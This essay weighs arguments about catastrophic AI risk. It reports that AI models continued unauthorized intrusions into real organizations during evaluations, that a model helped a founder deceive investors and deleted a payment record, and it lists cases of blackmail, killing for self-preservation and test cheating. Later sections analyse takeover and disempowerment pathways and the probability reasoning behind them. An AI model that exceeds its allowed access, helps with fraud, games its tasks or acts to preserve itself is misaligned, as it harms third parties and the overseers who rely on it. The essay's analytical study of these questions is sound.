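People did respond once they understood what had happened. OpenAI published a plan for stronger controls, and its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

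The cause was partly a human mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them connected. The models had orders to break into a target and find a hidden piece of information. When they reached real companies, they generally assumed the companies were part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in four runs that it had reached a real system and continued each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was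 real and stopped.

Anthropic reports no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That judgment fits most of the behavior it describes, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model kept behaving the same way after its belief changed. Anthropic is also judging its own product and its own mistake, and was still arranging an independent review by METR when it published.

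None of the main accounts depends on this kind of error, but the incidents show that a system can cause harm outside a test without seeking power or having hidden goals. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but this is only weak evidence that newer models are safer because, as Anthropic points out, the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### Little direct evidence on gradual disempowerment

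None of these studies tests the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, because an experiment that lasts a few hours can reveal an agent cheating but not an economy or a government losing its need for people. Their account therefore has less direct support than specification gaming has, but the lack of evidence hardly counts against it because these tests couldn't have detected the process.

The studies contain examples of smaller steps. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a dishonest founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to handle the payments to investors. In one run, the model sent misleading notices to 11 investors, left a suspicious $35,000 payment out of a reply to one of them, and removed that payment from a company record. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board meeting minutes. Kulveit and colleagues' account also allows for AI that does harm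 by obeying its user, but one founder's fraud doesn't show that people in general are losing influence.

Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack by examining about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the work to AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators often had to rely on conclusions they couldn't fully check. They say they couldn't have done the job in that time without AI.

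Christiano expected people to turn to AI when the systems they oversee become too complicated to follow. This is one example, but the investigators recognized the problem and warned readers about it. Better evidence would come from following companies and governments for years as they use more AI, to see whether they respond less to the people they serve and whether they can still take work back from AI when they try.

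### "Alien" and "human" drives

People can agree on what an AI did and still disagree about what it reveals. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases as evidence that AI systems have alien drives that only mostly coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues quote the list:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
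- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues think every case shows instead that AI resembles people. They note that Hitler was human, that people also cheat, flatter and blackmail, and that such behavior is rare in both people and chatbots. If AI turns out to be morally similar to us, they argue, anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI.

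Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the idea that it is easy to make AI nice, and the six cases count against that idea. Barnett and colleagues instead compare the theory with the idea that AI has human-like drives. The cases don't count against this idea at all, since people do most of the things described in them.

But behavior that looks human may not come from a human motive. Developers train these models on human writing, so a model with strange aims might still act on them in familiar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its real aims because training taught it to imitate people. By the same reasoning, blackmail that resembles a scene from a thriller is weak evidence of alien aims.

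Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model learned blackmail from people, since training that included new stories greatly reduced it. But the model had apparently copied people's idea of a dangerous machine rather than the way people usually behave. The cheating in OpenAI's training runs seems to have a different source, because reward strengthened it, whether or not the model first learned it from people.

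Whether bad behavior is rare also depends on the situation. Very few chatbot users will see anything like the attack on Hugging Face, but most of the agents that found the message board at its height joined in. Those agents were working without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so neither rate can be used to estimate the other. Even human-like drives would not guarantee safety, because people have often used great power to do terrible things.

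An experiment could help distinguish human-like drives from alien ones if the two accounts predicted different results. Researchers could train two models on different collections of human writing, one of which leaves out stories about rebellious machines, and then train both with the same rewards. They could then give each model unfamiliar choices that could make it do much worse at its assigned task, and for which human writing has no obvious example to copy. If the models misbehaved in different ways that matched their training texts, and their behavior changed when researchers changed those texts, that would favor human-like drives. If both repeatedly gave up success at their tasks for the same strange outcome that no person would want, and changing the texts made no difference, that would favor alien drives.

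## Whether rival pathways raise or lower the probability of catastrophe

Some advocates claim that many routes to a catastrophe make it more likely, while some critics claim that conflicts between the routes make it less credible. Both claims are about probability, so simple arithmetic can test them. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates, unless they are attributed to a named author.

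Suppose that takeoff will be either fast or slow. By the *law of total probability*,

chance of catastrophe = (chance of fast takeoff × risk if it is fast) + (chance of slow takeoff × risk if it is slow)

If fast and slow AI takeoff are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, the total risk is 15%. This averaging works only when the possibilities don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. Pathways to catastrophe often overlap, as when people slowly lose influence to AI and then face a takeover. The risks from different pathways can be added only if each catastrophe is counted once, for example under the pathway that made it irreversible.

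The law tells one person how to be consistent. It does not tell anyone how to combine the beliefs of two people who disagree.

### Two people with different favorites

Ana and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but they divide it differently.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Ben | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Average | 5% | 5% | 10% |

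Someone who learned about takeovers from Ana and about gradual disempowerment from Ben might add Ana's estimate for takeover to Ben's estimate for gradual disempowerment and get 16%, a total neither of them believes. This sum leaves out each person's doubts about the other pathway. A critic can make the opposite mistake by adding Ana's low estimate for gradual disempowerment to Ben's low estimate for takeover, which gives 4%.

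Either sum could be reasonable if we had grounds to trust Ana on one pathway and Ben on the other. If Ana had studied takeovers for years and barely looked at gradual disempowerment, and Ben had done the opposite, 16% might be about right. If people tend to exaggerate the risk from whatever they work on, 4% might be better. Without such grounds, the total stays at 10%. The nearly even split among the safety researchers surveyed in 2020 is therefore no reason by itself to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

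### When the premises conflict

Suppose Ana is 90% sure takeoff will be fast. She sees a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is fast and none if it is slow. Ben is 90% sure takeoff will be slow, and he sees a 20% risk if it is slow and none if it is fast.

Ana: (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 18%

Ben: (0.1 × 0%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 18%

The average of their totals is 18%. But we could also average their beliefs one at a time. They would then give a fast takeoff a 50% chance on average, and the average risk would be 10% at either speed:

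(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 10%

Both calculations are correct. They differ because Ana and Ben each see danger in the future they consider likely, and averaging their beliefs separately removes that correlation.

To choose between the methods, suppose takeoff turns out to be fast. Ana gave this a 90% chance and Ben gave it 10%, so anyone who had trusted them equally should now trust Ana nine times as much about takeoff. Averaging the totals would put the risk at 18%, because it assumes that this trust extends to her view of the danger. The risk would be 10% if the beliefs were averaged separately, which assumes that being right about the speed is no evidence of how well she judges the danger.

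The first method suits people whose beliefs all follow from one view. Ana might think that a small improvement in an AI's reasoning brings an enormous gain in ability, and so expect takeoff to be both fast and dangerous. The second method suits people who judge each question on separate evidence, such as chip supply for the speed of takeoff and the history of regulation for the danger.

Choosing which claims to trust produces an even wider range of estimates here. A reader who believed both warnings would put the risk at 20% whatever the speed, while one who believed both reassurances would put it at zero, because Ana thinks a slow takeoff is safe and Ben thinks a fast one is. Critics would have a very strong case if advocates refuted one another in this way, but an advocate who emphasizes one danger need not dismiss the other. Kulveit, for example, worries about both.

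The disagreement might also change Ana's mind. If she decided that Ben was as well informed as she was, she might lower her confidence in a fast takeoff to 50%. If she still thought that only a fast takeoff was dangerous, her total would fall from 18% to 10%. If she had seen a 20% risk at either speed, her total would have stayed at 20%. Disagreement about a premise should therefore worry advocates whose conclusion depends on it. According to Adamczewski, Bostrom's case depended heavily on a sudden jump in ability, but Harms denies that Yudkowsky and Soares's case does.

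### Many routes to one outcome

Kaj Sotala worked out the disjunctive argument in detail. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he complained that most discussion followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He thought this made people overlook other dangers and invited the fair criticism that such a specific story has many "burdensome details". He preferred to argue that A or B or C could happen, and that any one of them could be disastrous.

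He looked for alternatives at each step of the usual story:

- An AI might not need superintelligence if it were good enough at one dangerous skill, such as manipulating people, attacking computer networks or making biological weapons.
- It might not need to escape. Its owners could release it for profit, for a crime, on principle, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. It could also remain an official adviser whose advice nobody dared to reject.
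- It might not wait until it was sure to win. If several AIs were preparing to take over, each would have a reason to act early in case another moved first.

In one scenario, many fairly weak AIs rebel despite poor odds of success because each expects a stronger rival to appear. They do terrible damage before people contain them.

If one step of an argument can be true in several ways, that step is more likely, but the other steps are not. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI skilled in science and engineering could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of these would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. If so, it is close to certain that such an AI would quickly outperform people. Suppose this step had seemed 50% likely, and the rest of the argument had a 10% chance of being true if the step was.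 Making the step certain would raise the probability of the whole argument from 5% to 10%, and listing more advantages could not raise it further.

Sotala's alternatives also lead to different outcomes. He included disasters that kill ten million people or more, most of which would not be existential catastrophes, so his list is longer than a list of routes to extinction would be. He argued that a lesser disaster could weaken institutions and so make a later AI failure worse, but this adds a step to the argument for existential catastrophe.

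The total also depends on how the routes are related. Suppose there are five routes with a 6% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%

But suppose that all five require AI systems to seek power, which has a 20% chance, and that each route then has a 30% chance. Each still has a 6% chance overall, because 20% × 30% = 6%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the total is

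0.20 × (1 − 0.70⁵) ≈ 17%

Other relationships give other totals:

| How the five routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 30% |
| Independent | 27% |
| All need one premise with a 20% chance | 17% |
| All happen together or not at all | 6% |

Increasing the number of routes from five to ten would raise the total to 46% if the routes were independent, but only to about 19% if they had the shared premise. With the shared premise, the total could never exceed 20%, however many routes people thought of. The shared premise is the more realistic model for many of the best-known accounts, since eight of the ten that DeepMind's safety team reviewed end with AI systems seeking power.

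Critics who complain that a new story always replaces the one they have refuted might do better to argue against the premise those stories share. Disproving one of the five routes would lower the total probability of catastrophe from 17% to 15%, while halving the probability of the shared premise would lower the total to 8%.

With a shared premise, the failure of one route also counts against the others. If one of the five had its chance and did not happen, the probability that AI systems seek power would fall from 20% to about 15%:

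(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ 0.94 ≈ 15%

If the routes were independent, the failure of one would leave the rest as likely as before.

Routes to catastrophe can also make each other more likely. Sotala pointed out in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), that an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about harms that build up across society.

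Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 5% in a stable society and 20% after a severe crisis that society survives. If such a crisis has a 30% chance, the total is

(0.30 × 20%) + (0.70 × 5%) = 9.5%

Someone who assumed that society would remain stable would estimate 5%. Overlap between routes is therefore a reason to expect a combined probability lower than the sum of their separate probabilities. But if one harm makes later disasters more likely, that is a reason to expect a higher probability than an estimate that ignores this effect would give.

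### Detailed stories and long lists of steps

Every detail that might turn out false makes a story less probable. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance. If 30% of possible takeovers involve engineered disease, and half of those involve an automated laboratory, then

- the chance that AI takes over is 10%
- the chance that it takes over using engineered disease is 3%
- the chance that it does so with disease made in an automated laboratory is 1.5%

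This is why Sotala worried about burdensome details. But telling the detailed story does not lower the probability of a takeover below 10%. A critic who proved that engineered disease could never work would lower it by at most 3 percentage points, and by less if the AI would have used another method instead. An advocate can't use the story to raise the estimate either, unless it reveals a route that the estimate left out.

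Advocates also object to estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. If a disaster requires several conditions, it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If any one of several conditions is enough, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% from six premises is of the first kind.

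Soares has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages. If each of ten stages has an 80% chance, multiplying those chances gives only about 11%. Such an estimate can be too low.

Multiplying separate probabilities for each step toward catastrophe can understate the risk, because the steps may be correlated. Someone might give a 50% chance that an AI is capable of taking over and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it, for a total of 25%. But an AI that capable would be hard to stop. If the chance that people fail is 80% once such an AI exists, the total is 40%. Carlsmith's six estimates allow for this, because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Anyone who thinks he still underestimated the risk has to argue that particular estimates are too low, not just that he multiplied six of them.

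Some disasters may also happen without Carlsmith's steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that a disaster might happen if two conditions are both true or if a third is true. Carlsmith's steps describe power-seeking before 2070, so they leave out later disasters and catastrophes in which no AI seeks power. His estimate could therefore be right for the scenario he describes but too low for the total risk from AI.

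In 2022 Soares argued that survival was a small target for humanity because many things had to go right, in reply to people who had told him that destruction was the small target. A leading organization would need a way to use AI that kept others from destroying the world, and enough time to make its system safe. Researchers would have to foresee every fatal problem early enough to solve it. Managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody could be allowed to leak the technology. He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

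Saying that we survive only if A, B and C all go right is the same as saying that we are ruined if any of them goes wrong. Soares recognized that his list of requirements is therefore open to the complaint he makes about other people's lists of steps. A world competent enough to meet one requirement would probably meet others too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, in which case each of three requirements has a 90% chance of going right. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each requirement then has a 42% chance overall, and treating the three as independent gives a 7% chance of survival:

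0.42³ ≈ 7%

Taking competence into account gives a much higher chance:

(0.20 × 0.90³) + (0.80 × 0.30³) ≈ 17%

Soares accepted that listing more problems could not lower the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that chance was small, citing the US government's poor response to COVID-19. His estimate therefore depends more on this judgment than on the number of problems he listed. A reader pointed out that Soares also relied on an unlisted premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. People could also survive if that premise is wrong.

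### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the risk by listing ways to avoid it. They describe four layers of protection, assume that humanity survives if any one of them holds, and explain why each might fail.

- **Technical plateau.** Scientists never learn how to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. But AI may help to improve itself, and millions of AIs with merely human abilities could be dangerous if they controlled weapons and much of the economy.
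- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans such AI. But companies and countries are in a race that nobody wants to leave first. A terrible accident might persuade them, though the accidents most likely to do so are also the least likely to happen.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI has no reason to destroy humanity. But people and AI may compete for resources and control. If an AI simply left people alone, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit.
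- **Oversight.** People reliably detect dangerous AI and disable it. But every safeguard sometimes fails, and even small risks add up over a long time.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails. Each chance is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the method remains correct even if the layers tend to fail together. They give five example sets of numbers. The middle columns of the table show the chance that each layer works if the ones before it fail.

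| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Modest differences about each layer can produce large differences in the result. The pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, for which the two estimates are 34.39% and 99.99%, a factor of about three. In another example, a person gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The resulting risk is between about 32% (0.75⁴) and 81%, though Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as about 24%.

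Their main conclusion is that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Even someone who gave the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity would need at least 75% confidence in alignment and oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%:

20% × 25% = 5%

The 5% estimate covers a few thousand years, and it includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include a future in which AI governs people but leaves them free in their private lives. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for human extinction within ten years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A steady risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand.

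Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave aside how AI would destroy humanity, so people who expect different pathways can use the same model, but each layer then has to work against all of those pathways. An AI with no wish to harm anyone would meet their definition of alignment, but it could still take part in gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even if every AI did what its user asked. The alignment layer might therefore succeed and humanity still lose its autonomy.

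The model could also overestimate the risk by omitting ways to survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, observes that the model reverses the usual reasoning by starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what might prevent this. The model then counts any unlisted way of surviving as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues say that others could add a layer for "other survival stories". If that layer had a 50% chance of working when the other four failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3%.

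Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that they doubt people could deter vastly more powerful AIs, and point out that even nations pose a serious risk of causing extinction over thousands of years. The reply supports their estimate for that long period but offers little help in estimating the risk over the next few decades.

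### A claimed conflict inside one argument

Ana and Ben can hold conflicting premises without either being inconsistent. A single argument that needs two incompatible claims has a more serious problem, because it gives no support to its conclusion. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument for AI risk has this kind of flaw. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites it as one of very few rigorous academic criticisms of the case for AI risk.

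Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the "orthogonality thesis".)

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is about *general* intelligence, which resembles human intelligence and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill in achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

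Müller and Cannon give the example of an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Advocates assume it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To work this out, it has to consider things outside the game. They ask why it wouldn't then also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. A system that can't consider anything outside the game is no threat to humanity, and existing Go programs are superhuman players of this kind.

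Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but he thinks it would rarely change them, because its present goal is the only standard it has for judging other goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the one it has.

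Häggström allows for exceptions in which an AI would change its own goal. If an AI's goal were to make paperclips, a more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless it changed that goal, and promise to make a huge number of paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

He treats moral thoughts the same way. Müller and Cannon suggest that the Go program might realize that killing everyone has "negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent system would reject it. If it means more suffering, the system could see that the claim is true and not care.

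Dung reaches a similar conclusion in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He argues that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and have no wish to act on them. He answers the objection that humans revise their goals by arguing that they don't revise basic drives such as the need for food, and that AI systems may differ from humans anyway. He also cites video-game programs that learned to collect points by moving in endless circles, whose skill didn't make their goal more sensible.

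The mathematician Häggström and the philosopher Dung consider whether objective moral truths could rescue Müller and Cannon's argument. Häggström thinks this would require that such truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that anyone who knows them acts on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. His estimate is roughly 10% over the next hundred years. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe, because the true morality could favor replacing them. Bostrom discusses the possibility that it would require turning as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure.

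Dung argues that the third condition is less reassuring than it seems. Some philosophers hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If so, an AI that called killing wrong and then killed everyone would not have made a sincere moral judgment, but the catastrophe would still have happened.

These replies show that the two premises can use the same notion of intelligence, so the argument does not contradict itself. They don't show that dangerous goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of moving from the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal to a stronger claim about how likely it is to be hostile. This criticism bears more directly on the size of the risk, because the orthogonality thesis rules out a guarantee of safety but is consistent with either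 a 1% or a 90% chance of dangerous goals.

Dung allows that goals and abilities may be connected in practice. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that a system may need to learn moral sensitivity to become good at understanding the world in general. He also leaves open whether developers could train a superintelligence's broad abilities using just any goal.

Experiments on present systems give some support to each side. Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, as Häggström and Dung would expect. But when Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on ethical advice, its behavior improved greatly, so moral reasoning can affect what an AI does, at least after developers train the model on it.

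## Whether vagueness and a surplus of arguments count against the case

Combining people's probabilities correctly helps little if the probabilities come from bad reasoning. Critics suspect they do, for two reasons. They think people who give many different arguments for one conclusion probably chose the conclusion first. They also say nobody can test a prediction of catastrophe without an account of how it would happen.

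### The comparison with tariffs

Two of Mechanize's founders questioned the surplus of arguments in March 2025, when they still worked for the research group Epoch AI. In the podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), Erdil said that a hundred economists asked why tariffs are usually a bad idea would all give basically the same argument, about comparative advantage and the gains from trade. He said that people who expect AI to kill everyone give many different reasons, which he called a sign of motivated reasoning. Barnett added that the pattern doesn't show that any particular argument is wrong, but that he would expect people who had worked independently to reach different conclusions too.

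Erdil made the same complaint about economists who think AI won't matter much. Some expect strict regulation, and others expect the technology to take a very long time. Still others think growth depends on good institutions rather than the amount of research, or see no way for AI to make a haircut much more pleasant.

The comparison with tariffs leaves out how each group is defined. People count as economists whatever they think of tariffs, so their agreement is informative. Advocates are by definition people who think AI poses a serious risk, so someone who studies the same arguments and ends up unworried, as Barnett and Erdil did, counts as a critic instead. Independent thinkers have reached different conclusions. For example, the skeptics and the worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' project still disagreed widely after weeks of debating the same material. Erdil's complaint has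 more force against the economists, because nobody becomes an economist by holding a view about AI.

### Stating the suspicion as a ratio

The suspicion depends on how surprising the surplus of arguments would be in each case:

K = chance of so many unlike arguments if the conclusion is false ÷ chance of so many if it is true

A surplus of arguments should lower someone's estimate of catastrophe if it is more likely to appear around a false conclusion than a true one. Suppose those chances are 90% and 60%. The surplus is then 1.5 times as likely if the conclusion is false, so learning of it should divide the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. Someone who started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 1 to 6, or about 14%.

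| K | Estimate that started at 20% | Estimate that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 8% | 75% |
| 10 | 2% | 47% |

Nobody has measured K. A researcher could try by collecting past warnings of disaster, some right and some wrong, and counting the different arguments people made for each one beforehand. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) mentions a few candidates. People ignored the dangers of leaded petrol and the Chornobyl reactor, while the catastrophes predicted from Malthusian population growth and the Y2K computer bug did not happen. Even these cases would be hard to score, because programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterward.

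Without such a study, the best anyone can do is ask what would produce a surplus of arguments in each case.

### Why a false conclusion could attract many arguments

The blogger 1a3orn wrote an essay called *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges summarizes it as saying that people believe in inevitable doom mainly because it is a compelling meme, rather than because of any particular argument, and that having many arguments is no merit. If this is right, refuting one argument won't change many minds, because few people relied on it.

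*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of skeptics' objections, includes a similar objection that AI risk sounds like fiction, which helps the idea spread. But a frightening story can spread quickly whether or not it is true, so its appeal is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe it, and only a weak reason to think they are wrong.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised a related worry about which arguments people find and pass on. Suppose the arguments for danger and for safety are equally good, but nine times as many people look for arguments that AI is dangerous as look for arguments that it is safe. If they all find arguments at the same rate, 90% of the arguments in circulation will be for danger. The number of arguments on each side then depends mostly on how many people looked for them.

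Erdil uses coin tosses to explain how this can mislead people. In 1,000 tosses, about 500 will come up heads, so someone who wants to show that most were heads can point to hundreds of examples, even if most were tails. He thinks people should look for the cases that fit their theory worst, and says he has never seen believers in AI doom do this with their failed predictions. He may be right about the people he had in mind, but some people who worry about AI do look for weaknesses in the case. Grace, for example, published a long list of gaps in the argument and asked readers to respond.

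Discounting a pile of arguments is different from counting it as evidence against the conclusion. Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, ignores long lists completely, because he could answer a hundred arguments for doom with a hundred for the opposite. He groups together the short arguments, most of which say that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and gives them all one "bit" of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, so an estimate of 13% rises to about 23%:

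(2 × 13) ÷ (2 × 13 + 87) ≈ 23%

Zoellner himself gives the result as 30%. Either way, he treats the idea that many weak arguments share as slight support for the conclusion. One reader replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete, so the answer depends mainly on a person's initial estimate. This reader started near 50% because no species has ever built something smarter than itself.

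### Why a true conclusion could attract many too

One defense of the advocates is that young fields often agree on a result before they understand it. In the 1950s, doctors had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, long before anyone could explain in detail how smoke damages cells. But those doctors had data on deaths, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. Most of the evidence about superintelligence consists of arguments about how it would behave, so disagreement about those arguments matters more.

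Forecasts of AI progress are a closer parallel. Early believers in rapid progress disagreed about whether it would come from programs that learn to play games, programs that rewrite themselves, or ever larger networks. Many could be wrong about the method and still right about the progress, because they based their forecasts on the growth of computing power. This example helps advocates only if they also share a premise that supports their conclusion.

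Advocates say they do. The last step of Grace's outline allows for either a sudden or a gradual loss of control, and eight of the ten accounts that DeepMind's team reviewed end with AI systems seeking power. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, admits that warnings about AI typically came without a systematic argument and tries to supply one. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises include that AI capable of this is practically possible by then, that competition will lead someone to build it, and that making it safe is a hard technical problem.

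Barnett anticipated this reply on the podcast. When someone writes down a standard argument, he said, a much larger part of the community calls it terrible and points to another. He is right that a shared core has to be one that advocates accept, but it also has to be specific. "AI will seek power that people didn't mean it to have" is specific, but it leaves out the account of Kulveit and colleagues, who think people could lose control even if every AI did what its user asked. A core that also covered their account would explain less, because it could include little more than the claim that AI will become very capable and people will fail to stay in charge.

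Erdil expects AI to speed up growth by doing research and by making it possible to accumulate labor as people now accumulate capital. He finds this more credible because economists worked out the theory behind it without thinking about AI. Part of the advocates' case meets the same standard. By 1998, researchers were describing programs that exploited badly designed rewards, and economists have long studied what happens when employees' interests differ from their employers'. No comparable theory supports the further step from such problems to a permanent loss of human control.

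Advocates can also point out that their opponents disagree with one another. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the claims that predictions of enormous change usually fail, that market prices don't reflect an expectation of superintelligence soon, and that people invent AI doom out of a psychological need for something like a god. Gyges collects arguments from several writers, some of whom think alignment is fairly easy and one of whom opposes a pause for political reasons. Koçak and colleagues found dozens of causal stories on each side, so any suspicion raised by a surplus of arguments applies to both conclusions and largely cancels out.

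Disagreement among critics may not completely cancel out disagreement among advocates. Someone who argues that a chain of steps leads to catastrophe needs every step to hold, while critics can each reject a different step and all be right. We should therefore expect critics to disagree somewhat more. But this excuses only people who doubt the advocates' argument. Anyone who claims that AI will be safe needs an argument of their own. Barnett and colleagues, for example, argue that developers will make AI safe by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong, as engineers did with cars and planes.

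For advocates as a group, then, K is probably not far above 1, because a large community would produce many arguments whether the danger was real or not. K could be much higher for one person who produces a new argument every time an old one fails and never becomes less confident. The word "doom" makes this easy to do without noticing. *Varieties of doom* describes sometimes giving a 12% chance of doom in private conversations, but feeling that the word combined several concepts. A person who stops expecting extinction and starts expecting a permanent loss of influence can keep giving the same probability of "doom", even though it now refers to a different outcome.

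### Theories that fit whatever happens

The second objection, raised by Khlaaf, is that nobody could prove the extinction prediction wrong. Barnett and colleagues turn this into a general criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. They think a theory of how training shapes AI should predict something about the systems that come before superintelligence, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

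Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict today's language models or how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way. When the models arrived, the two said their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which is false but at least began with something people saw.

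They also object to the claim that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and one could list many sinister reasons for sharing food, but nobody takes the idea seriously without specific evidence.

The cookie example is persuasive because we know from experience that almost no coworkers are poisoners. The cookies themselves prove little, since a poisoner would bring them too. We have some experience of this kind with present AI systems, as Barnett and colleagues emphasize, but none with systems that could take over the world. The example therefore supports trusting current chatbots more than it supports trusting their successors.

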